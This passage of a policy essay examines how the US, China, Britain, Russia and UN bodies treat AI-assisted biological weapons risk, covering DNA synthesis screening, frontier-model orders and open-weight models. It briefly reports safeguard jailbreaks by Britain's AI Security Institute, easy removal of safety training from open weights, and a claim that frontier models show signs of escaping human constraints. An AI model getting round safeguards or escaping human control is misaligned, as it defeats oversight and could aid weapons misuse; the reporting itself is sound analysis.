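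The AI pages are mainly about competition with China, military targeting, and keeping humans in control. They mention AI's "potential to aid in weapons and systems design" but do not specify which weapons. The pages on weapons of mass destruction warn that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" and list bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing as examples. AI is not on the list, though bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, is closely related.

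The biological threats in the 2026 assessment come from states. The agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably know how to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. They say that Iran, before the war of 2026, had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that most states with chemical or biological programmes want the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings. The terrorism pages describe al-Qaeda, ISIS and lone attackers who use vehicles and other simple means, and do not mention biological weapons.

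Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, also kept the two subjects separate when she presented the assessment to the Senate. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) discusses AI and weapons design in a passage on the battlefield, and mentions the growing threat of "chemical and biological warfare capabilities" in a separate line a little later.

In 2024 the agencies linked AI to possible new chemical weapons, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), was arranged by adversary: criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It had no chapter on technology or on weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 edition gave both subjects their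 own pages and made AI a major theme, but it did not restore the connection between them.

The assessment does not support the claim that terrorists will soon use AI to make biological weapons. The agencies may still see a danger, since the assessment is short, deals primarily with the coming year, and says in its foreword that policymakers can get more in a classified setting. The Pentagon's advisers have been readier to connect AI with biological threats. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a RAND paper published a month after the assessment, argues that AI could give both states and non-state actors more sophisticated CBRN capabilities. However, the paper is a research agenda and mostly lists questions that still need answers.

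### The June 2026 order on frontier models

By June 2026 the administration had become somewhat less hostile to AI rules than it was at first. The executive order Trump signed on June 2 invites developers to show certain new models to the government up to 30 days before other partners get access. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing system.

The order focuses on hacking. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. These tests decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and so fall under the early-access arrangement. The rest of the order, in McDermott's summary, deals with defending government networks, finding and patching software flaws, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. None of the four areas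 concerns biology. A model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking would apparently not count as a covered frontier model.

AI developers were asking for broader measures at the time. That month Anthropic published a proposal to make frontier developers test for four catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency, with biological weapons listed first, ahead of cyber operations. Two days after the order, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA manufacturers in signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a public letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise. The signatories asked Congress to make the screening of DNA orders compulsory. This suited the AI companies because the duty would fall on another industry,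 but several DNA manufacturers signed too.

### How synthesis screening works

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA usually orders it by entering its sequence on a supplier's website. Before making the DNA, suppliers that screen orders use software to compare the sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that contribute to the harm done by a dangerous organism or toxin. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, then fill, refuse or report the order.

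Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) explains that under the 2024 framework, the software examined stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a stricter standard due in October 2026. Examining shorter stretches catches more dangerous sequences but also matches more harmless DNA by chance, which means more work for the supplier. The framework let suppliers choose their own software, exempt sequences that pose no known risk, and vouch for their own compliance.

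NIST has warned that AI-designed sequences might get past current screening software, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, and colleagues reported in *Science* that several screening programs missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. Updates to the software closed most of the gap. Nobody made the proteins in that study, so it did not test whether the designs were dangerous.

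### The screening policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026, is the firmest American measure on AI and biology so far. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, only from certified suppliers.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that, to qualify, suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the screening systems by trying to fool them. The screening software will send flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.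 A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties are the biggest change from 2024. A false assurance can count as fraud against the government, and violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university.

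The policy has large gaps. The main one is that companies, laboratories and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but nothing requires them to, and a firm that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The non-state actors who worry governments most, such as sects and lone individuals, do not usually hold federal grants. The policy may still affect them if screening becomes the norm across the industry, as its drafters hope.

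*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, relays other objections from scientists that were reported in the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but sees a gap below its 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for all this work.

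AI developers are mostly outside it too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, "not necessarily" on those who build design tools or AI models. It also finds no overarching federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers specific listed agents and toxins.

The 2024 framework was due to start binding federally funded customers on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump ordered its replacement. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, strongly supported the order's call for "a commonsense approach" to screening and sent OSTP suggestions for carrying it out, but only after the August 2025 deadline for the new policy had passed. Senator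 Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to OSTP the following June and recalled what the 2023 order had required on synthetic DNA. The new policy came out in November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect only in October 2027. That will be almost two and a half years after Trump's order, and several generations of AI models will have come out in the meantime.

Congress could extend screening to every buyer. NTI wants it to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than a White House policy, which the next president can rewrite. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks the politics are unusually favourable, with both parties and much of the industry in support. She warns, though, that the industry could shape the rules to suit itself. She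 also suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

### Whether the evidence justifies the security language

Sceptics think the evidence does not yet support the language of national security. The Congressional Research Service notes that an AI-generated design is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, and that many designs may not be viable. The 2023 order commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded in March 2025 that no available AI tool could design a new virus from scratch. Sceptics can also cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

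Security language also has drawbacks for scientists. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Gronvall as saying that the July 2026 research policy seemed intended "to put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought the wording so vague that the policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive.

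The usual reply is that evidence in this field goes out of date quickly. Six months after the National Academies reported, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers started from a known one, so the finding does not flatly contradict the Academies. But if a government takes two and a half years to put a screening rule into force, it can't really wait for proof before starting.

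A better reply to the sceptics, at least for DNA screening, is that the measure does not depend on the claim about AI. Scientists recreated horsepox in 2017 without a chatbot, so checking DNA orders made sense then and would still make sense if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The same is true of much of what *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser. The study covers AI models and DNA screening in one chapter on prevention, and later chapters cover detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering. Most of those measures would also help against a natural pandemic. The sceptics' case is stronger against measures that rest on the claim about AI alone, such as restrictions on what a model may tell a biologist, but the US government has imposed hardly any of those.

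The opposite complaint is that Washington pays too little attention to biology because its focus has shifted to cyber. The June 2026 order and the intelligence agencies' writing on AI that March are both good evidence for this. One defence of the order is that AI-assisted hacking was already happening. Gabbard's statement mentioned an August 2025 case in which criminals used an AI tool to extort governments and hospitals, and there was no comparable biological attack. A model's hacking ability is also easier to test, because an evaluator can run the model on a practice network and see what it breaks into, whereas an equally thorough biological test would mean making a pathogen.

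The complaint seems right about models, since biology was central to the tests the government planned in 2024 but had no place in the early-access scheme of 2026. It seems wrong about materials, because over the same period DNA screening went from something the government encouraged to something it can enforce, at least on paper. Addressing biology through materials rather than models would be reasonable if controls on materials reliably stopped attackers, since hackers, unlike biological attackers, need no supplier who might refuse them. But the Belfer Center lists insiders, unscreened vendors and open models outside any company's safety system among the things that weaken the physical barriers, and the November policy deals with only some of the vendors.

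## How China, Britain, Russia and United Nations bodies describe the same threat

American officials have mostly described the danger by who might cause it, such as the "non-expert" of the 2023 order or the "malicious actors" of the 2025 action plan. Other governments use similar language. Chinese standards writers warn of terrorists, British testers measure how much a chatbot helps a novice, and Russian diplomats have proposed a treaty against biological terrorism. But these governments often have different dangers in mind, so two delegations could agree on a sentence about terrorists and biosecurity without agreeing on what it covers.

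### China's official texts

The clearest official Chinese text on AI and biological weapons is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency team issued it. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator.

The argument is that models learn from very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some can also look up documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the conclusion that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to acquire know-how "and even to design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons.

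*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a proposal to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. This would do little to stop a model from looking the material up, which is one of the routes the framework describes. The framework also warns that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but it recommends only that developers assess the flaws of open-weight models more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, but they consider the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Chinese companies release many open-weight models.

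The framework is not binding, but Chinese regulators tend to turn guidance into technical standards quickly. Ten days after its release, TC260 was looking for organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mainly for readers inside China, which makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a speech at the UN. But it covers nearly thirty risks, and China has adopted its binding AI rules so far mostly to control politically sensitive content.

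In the framework, "loss of control" can mean either that knowledge about weapons gets out or that an AI system escapes human command. CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition in Chinese writing of the phrase as applied to AI. It suggests the phrase means that a system stops following rules and human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A model that helps a terrorist by following instructions doesn't fit either description very well.

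Two months after the framework, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that mostly treats AI and biological weapons separately. Its biosecurity section warns about the misuse of new biotechnologies and promises to combat bioterrorism but does not mention AI, and its AI section covers only military uses. The section on chemical weapons, however, lists AI among the technologies that add to concern about dual-use chemicals. The American intelligence assessment of March 2026 also kept AI and biology separate, so the separation may reflect how governments divide up their work more than how they see the danger.

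In the white paper's chapter on non-proliferation, the Chinese government writes that scientific progress has made the risk of non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction "more multifaceted". But most of the biological measures it proposes are aimed at states. China wants a legally binding protocol to the BWC with an effective verification mechanism, and supports a new global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. It also objects to countries that restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". China could well raise that objection to American export controls on DNA-printing machines, even if their purpose was to stop terrorists.

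China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers bioterrorism and biological weapons as well as epidemics, laboratory safety, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes and the protection of the country's human genetic resources. The Chinese term *shengwu anquan* can refer both to preventing accidents and to preventing theft or misuse. Specialists writing in English call the first "biosafety" and the second "biosecurity".

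The most striking Chinese warning about AI by late 2026 came in 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on the challenges of global AI governance. 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI might even come to threaten human survival. The essay describes the people who misuse AI as "lawbreakers" who fake recordings of politicians and attack water and power systems. Its list of risks includes neither biological weapons nor terrorists.

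*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. However, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slower development. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), an extract on the journal's website, recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as public health monitoring. It also opposes stretching the idea of "national security" in AI, a phrase from President Xi's July 2026 speech, which *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (陈, 2026) quotes at length. In the same passage, Xi called for preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

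### Which Chinese bodies hold the file

No single Chinese body is responsible for both AI and biological weapons. China's State Council Information Office names the Foreign Ministry as the national contact point for the BWC, in a group that also includes the ministries of defence, science, public security and agriculture, the health commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Cyberspace Administration is the main AI regulator. China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call it pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI.

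When Chinese and American officials met about AI in Geneva in 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that both countries still lack an institution with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. The problem is probably worse for biology, since a useful delegation would also need people who understand pathogens.

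### What Chinese scholars add

Scholars in China connect AI, biology and terrorists more readily than most official texts do. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about the misuse of AI by non-state actors. These are scholars' views, not policy, though the report's publisher, CISS, also does research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, worries that AI condenses knowledge that used to take years of training, though she does not expect it to give a terrorist a new weapon overnight. She considers misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons unlikely but extremely severe in its consequences, and sees disinformation and cyberattacks as near-term dangers. Her evidence on weapons is almost entirely Western, including a test by OpenAI, a RAND paper on three models from 2024, and the International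 AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sceptical official in Beijing might discount such sources, but there may be few Chinese alternatives, since Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for testing frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, writes that language models make it easier for terrorists to obtain chemical and biological knowledge. However, the cases he documents involve propaganda, recruitment and the planning of ordinary violence, and he describes terrorists' use of the models as scattered and experimental. He recommends placing powerful models under multilateral export controls and having cloud companies check who trains models on their computers. His support for export controls is notable because Beijing often complains about them and CISS is well connected.

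Li Qiang, a legal scholar (not the premier of the same name), defines non-state actors as broadly as possible, including companies, universities, charities and loose alliances of hackers as well as terrorists and armed groups. He writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. Read literally, that would apply to Alibaba and Tencent, whose safety work he later praises. Li presumably means malicious groups here, but a treaty that used his definition would also group companies with them. None of the company measures he describes deals with biological weapons.

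Other experts give biological threats less priority or attribute them to a different cause. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. Her priorities for cooperation with the United States include cyberattacks, fraud, autonomous systems and nuclear command, but not biological weapons. She also warns against using "AI security" as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a respected think tank, does mention biological dangers, but as something that could follow if people lose control of AI, even without terrorist involvement.

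### Britain tests the models

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and chemical and biological misuse was among the first things it tested for. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, saying the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". The announcement gave chemical and biological weapons as the first example, followed by cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and was to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory.

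The change came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its own name that June. Xiao acknowledges that such changes are made for domestic reasons, but thinks they weakened the momentum for international cooperation, because talks framed around national security are more easily drawn into geopolitical rivalry. Her sentence on the renaming is hard to follow in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the old and new names are identical and she has to add the English in brackets.

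The new name seems to have made little difference to the institute's work on biology. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and it continued to test models for biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and that the best models were up to 90 percent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

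These results look more alarming than those of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The British figure on plans is evidence that models spread knowledge, but it does not show whether novices could carry out the plans.

The institute also tests safeguards. Its experts found ways around those of every system they examined, but this was becoming harder. Finding a general method of getting answers on biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Like its American counterpart, the institute relies on companies' cooperation for these tests.

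British biosecurity policy is broader. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together, on the grounds that they all require much the same surveillance and medical capacity. The synthesis screening guidance of October 2024 is more relevant to AI, but suppliers were not legally required to follow it.

### Russia accuses other states

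Russia's best-known claims about biological weapons concern a state rather than terrorists. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded laboratories there, through a Pentagon programme that began as an effort to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. Russian officials called this a weapons programme, although American officials described it as biosecurity and one of its aims was to keep pathogens away from terrorists.

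The Security Council discussed the accusation several times that spring. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia then used the BWC's procedures to call a formal consultative meeting of the members in September 2022, which ended without agreement. It next complained to the Security Council and asked it to set up a commission of inquiry. On November 2 only Russia and China voted for the commission. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

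The Council never investigated Russia's accusation against another permanent member under the BWC, so the vote alone does not show that the accusation was false. But Russia's evidence persuaded no other member except China, and Nakamitsu's statement counts against the accusation.

Russia has also presented itself as an opponent of biological terrorism. In 2016 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov proposed a new convention against chemical and biological terrorism. Like China, Russia says it wants a binding verification protocol for the BWC. Western governments have reason to doubt that Russia would comply with one, because the Soviet Union secretly violated the BWC.

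Russia has said much less about AI helping people who want biological weapons. When the Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject and preferred years of expert discussion elsewhere. Russia later voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its praise for Trump's plan to verify compliance with the BWC using AI is fairly consistent with this record, since the plan used AI to monitor states and put no limits on AI.

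### United Nations bodies divide the subject

Speakers at the same Council meeting in 2023 described the threat in different ways. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them build biological weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres warned of mass death if terrorists, criminals or states misused AI, and called its interaction with biotechnology alarming. China's ambassador compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and asked for assurance that "risks beyond human control do not occur", in a statement reprinted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

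The Council returned to AI in a high-level debate in September 2025. Guterres asked for human control over the use of force, common rules, protection against false information, and help for countries with little AI of their own. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Speakers disagreed much more about who would write the rules than about terrorists.

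A month earlier, the General Assembly had created an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, both limited to non-military matters. They could therefore take up a terrorist's misuse of a chatbot, but presumably not a government's weapons programme. In the report by 鲁 and colleagues, the researcher Zheng Lefeng wants China and the United States to make non-state actors an explicit priority in these bodies.

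The 1540 Committee, which monitors how states carry out Security Council Resolution 1540 on non-state actors, approaches AI through national law. In 2016 the Council asked states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they apply the resolution. AI is one such advance, but the resolution controls weapons and related materials, and it is unclear whether a general chatbot counts as either. A government could reasonably argue that its criminal law already covers anyone who uses a model to make a weapon, and choose not to regulate developers.

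UN counter-terrorism work treats AI as a tool for the police at least as often as a weapon for terrorists. *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a 2021 study by two UN bodies, included a speculative passage on biological weapons among many pages on hacking, drones and propaganda. In 2025, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime held a symposium on how AI could help prevent terrorism. That December, the UN Human Rights Office published a paper on protecting human rights from the dangers of governments using AI for that purpose.

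The BWC's members could address the subject more directly. In 2022 they asked their working group to develop a mechanism to review scientific and technological developments, and AI would be an obvious item for it. The mechanism could at least give rival states a shared description of what AI models can do. But the working group's consensus rule applies to the mechanism too.

### The same words with different meanings

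| | Main danger | AI systems meant | Favoured remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-experts, malicious actors, rival states | Frontier models and biological design tools | DNA screening, voluntary model tests |
| China, official texts | Terrorists and extremists; AI beyond human control | General models, including open-weight ones | Technical standards, UN-led rules, BWC verification |
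| China, CISS scholars | Terrorists and criminals, sometimes any private body | Mostly language models, especially open-weight ones | Staged release, customer checks, narrow cooperation |
| Britain | Novices, criminals and hostile states | Frontier models | Testing with companies, voluntary DNA screening |
| Russia | The United States and its partners; terrorists in treaty proposals | Seldom specified for biology | BWC verification, few new limits on AI |
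| UN bodies | Terrorists, criminals and states | Usually AI in general | National laws, human control, scientific review |

The word "biosecurity" could cause misunderstanding even in technical talks. For example, American officials might propose, as a biosecurity measure, that laboratories share more genetic data to detect an engineered outbreak early. Chinese officials might see this as a threat to biosecurity, because Chinese law treats genetic resources as something to protect from foreigners.

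The word "terrorist" is even harder to agree on. China regards the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a continuing terrorist threat, while the United States removed it from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed. In October 2022 Russia's financial monitoring agency added Meta, the American company that makes the open-weight Llama models, to its list of terrorists and extremists. Resolution 1540 leaves the word undefined, but that would be much harder to do in an agreement to share the names of suspects or cut off their access to AI models.

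## The argument that rivals can cooperate against non-state actors

Governments that mean different things by "biosecurity" or "terrorist" can still have a reason to work together. R. David Edelman, a former American official who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI with Chinese experts, gives a short version of the case in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Both countries, he says, worry about AI capabilities "falling into the hands of non-state actors", for biological weapons among other things, and they talk because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

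1. An attack by a non-state actor could harm both powers.
2. Neither power gains if such actors have the means to attack.
3. Each power's safety depends partly on the other's models and laboratories.
4. Joint steps need not limit or expose either side's own capabilities.
5. So this is a sensible first item for talks.

Few people dispute that a plague could hurt both countries. The main disagreement is over whether rivals can do anything useful about it together without giving something up.

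### Would both powers suffer, and could either gain?

*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) quotes Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute, who says that dangers of this kind "do not respect borders". The harm from past biological attacks, however, mostly stayed within one country. The Rajneeshee cult made people ill in one part of Oregon, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed people only in the United States. Teng's point is much stronger for a disease that passes from person to person, since nobody could keep it in the country where it started. But an attack using such a disease is also the hardest kind to carry out, so rivals mainly share an interest in preventing an unlikely but extremely harmful event.

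Shared harm doesn't guarantee cooperation. Covid-19 hurt both the United States and China badly, and the two governments spent much of 2020 blaming each other for it. One reply is that this is a reason to talk before an attack, when there is nobody to blame yet.

Most of the evidence that Trump and Xi themselves feel this shared interest comes from outsiders. Before the May 2026 Beijing summit, analysts in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* called AI-designed bioweapons a concern of both leaders. Wormuth wrote in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation* that the presidents had common interests in reducing biological risks. Neither source quotes either president saying so.

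One objection to the second premise is that states have often made use of terrorists who threaten other countries, and a power might tolerate an attack that hurt its rival more than itself. Sponsoring an attack with a contagious disease would be reckless, because the sponsor could not control where the disease spread. The objection is stronger for toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

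The disagreement over who is a terrorist matters less here because many safeguards work without settling it. A filter that blocks help with growing a dangerous virus blocks it for everyone, whatever their politics, and a DNA supplier can turn down a suspicious order without deciding whether the customer is a separatist or a freedom fighter. Two rivals could therefore cooperate fairly easily on rules about dangerous acts, even if they could hardly cooperate at all on lists of dangerous people.

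### Whose models and laboratories matter

American safety depends on Chinese developers mainly because of open-weight models. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* notes that the best of these models are Chinese, while the leading Western companies tend to keep theirs closed. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without its conversations being logged, easily remove its safety training, and train it further on biological data. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models, and treats them as a threat to American security.

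People all over the world use AI models. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, showing that Chinese models grew from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang uses this to criticise the comparison with nuclear weapons, which belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through a chain of command. AI capability is spread much more widely, so a hotline between two capitals would address only part of the risk.

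China depends less on American developers, since most of their best models run on the companies' own computers behind filters. But it still depends on them, because resellers have already got around Anthropic's controls, a thief could copy a model's weights, and American companies may soon release more open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed open models to counter China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Laboratories and suppliers also link the two countries. A customer turned away by an American DNA company might try a Chinese one, or vice versa.

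A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu played down the danger in an interview for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The engineer argued that today's best models are so large that most people lack the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one actor that could, the United States, already has stronger models. This is a decent argument about states, but it is weaker for a terrorist, who needs good answers to a limited number of questions and could rent the computers.

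The most awkward objection is that if Washington and Beijing agree on limits between themselves, other countries may release or promote models that fall outside them. Something similar happened in 2026, when the US Commerce Department, which had previously controlled only the chips, briefly put export controls on an AI model, Claude Fable 5. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro released one too, as Lawfare recounts. Japan's leading AI laboratory advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

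Still, many models from third countries are built on Chinese or American ones. Rio's was built on Alibaba's Qwen, which according to Cheung and Wang has more than 100,000 derivatives on one platform. If Alibaba kept dangerous biological knowledge out of the next Qwen, models built on it would start without that knowledge too. The two powers therefore have a lot of influence over future models but almost none over those already released. Other governments may also resent having the rules made for them. Edelman describes poorer countries at a UN conference in Geneva that felt they were "receivers, not givers" of the rules on AI, much as several governments felt about the NPT.

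### What cooperation would reveal

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the fourth premise most carefully and cites several precedents for it. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

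Bucknall and colleagues see four ways a state could lose by cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The research can make everyone's models more capable, or the rival's in particular. It can also expose secrets unrelated to AI, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in software they build together.

The seriousness of these risks depends on the task. Bucknall and colleagues consider it relatively safe to work on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights from theft, because this work mostly records what both sides already know. They also think verification research is fairly suitable. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. Testers look for the prompts that bring out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same prompts to improve its own models. Someone trying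 to build a dangerous model could also use the tests to measure progress. Tests for biological weapons abilities also draw on secret weapons knowledge.

This is a problem for an agenda item on AI and biology because both governments would first want to know which models are dangerous. They could agree on what to report and keep their tests private, but each would then have to take the other's results on trust.

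Some participants, including the former American officials whom Chow cites, also value the talks partly for what they expose. It is hard to make that case to Congress while assuring Chinese officials that the talks will expose nothing.

### What limits on open-weight models would cost each side

A notification channel requires little sacrifice, but holding back an open-weight model can lose a company customers and a government some of its influence. At present, these losses would be greater for China.

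*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces China's open models to two shocks in autumn 2022: American controls on advanced chips and the launch of ChatGPT. China has remained short of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much as the United States. Releasing a model's weights lets developers around the world improve it for free. It also gives Chinese chipmakers the full model, so they can adapt their chips to it. Companies have their own reasons to release weights too. A Zhipu manager explained that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning they won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers but may run its model on their own.

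The Chinese state also benefits, because its ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, with no supplier who could cut them off. Another Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese firms once sold in Africa, as a cheap way to enter new markets. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* lists more modest benefits: "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue".

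So an American proposal to limit open weights for fear of terrorists would look to Beijing a lot like a proposal to limit Chinese competition. Some people suspect American companies of the same motive. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has denied wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. It says that it has never sought one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

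The imbalance is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, American companies would also lose from a broad ban. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a joint letter against one, and that OpenAI added its name a few days later. Second, a limit could be narrow. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed that developers keep a model's weights private if someone could use them to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. Such a rule would not affect most models, but it would require a reliable test for the dangerous ones. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that a model that passes a poorly designed test spreads worldwide.

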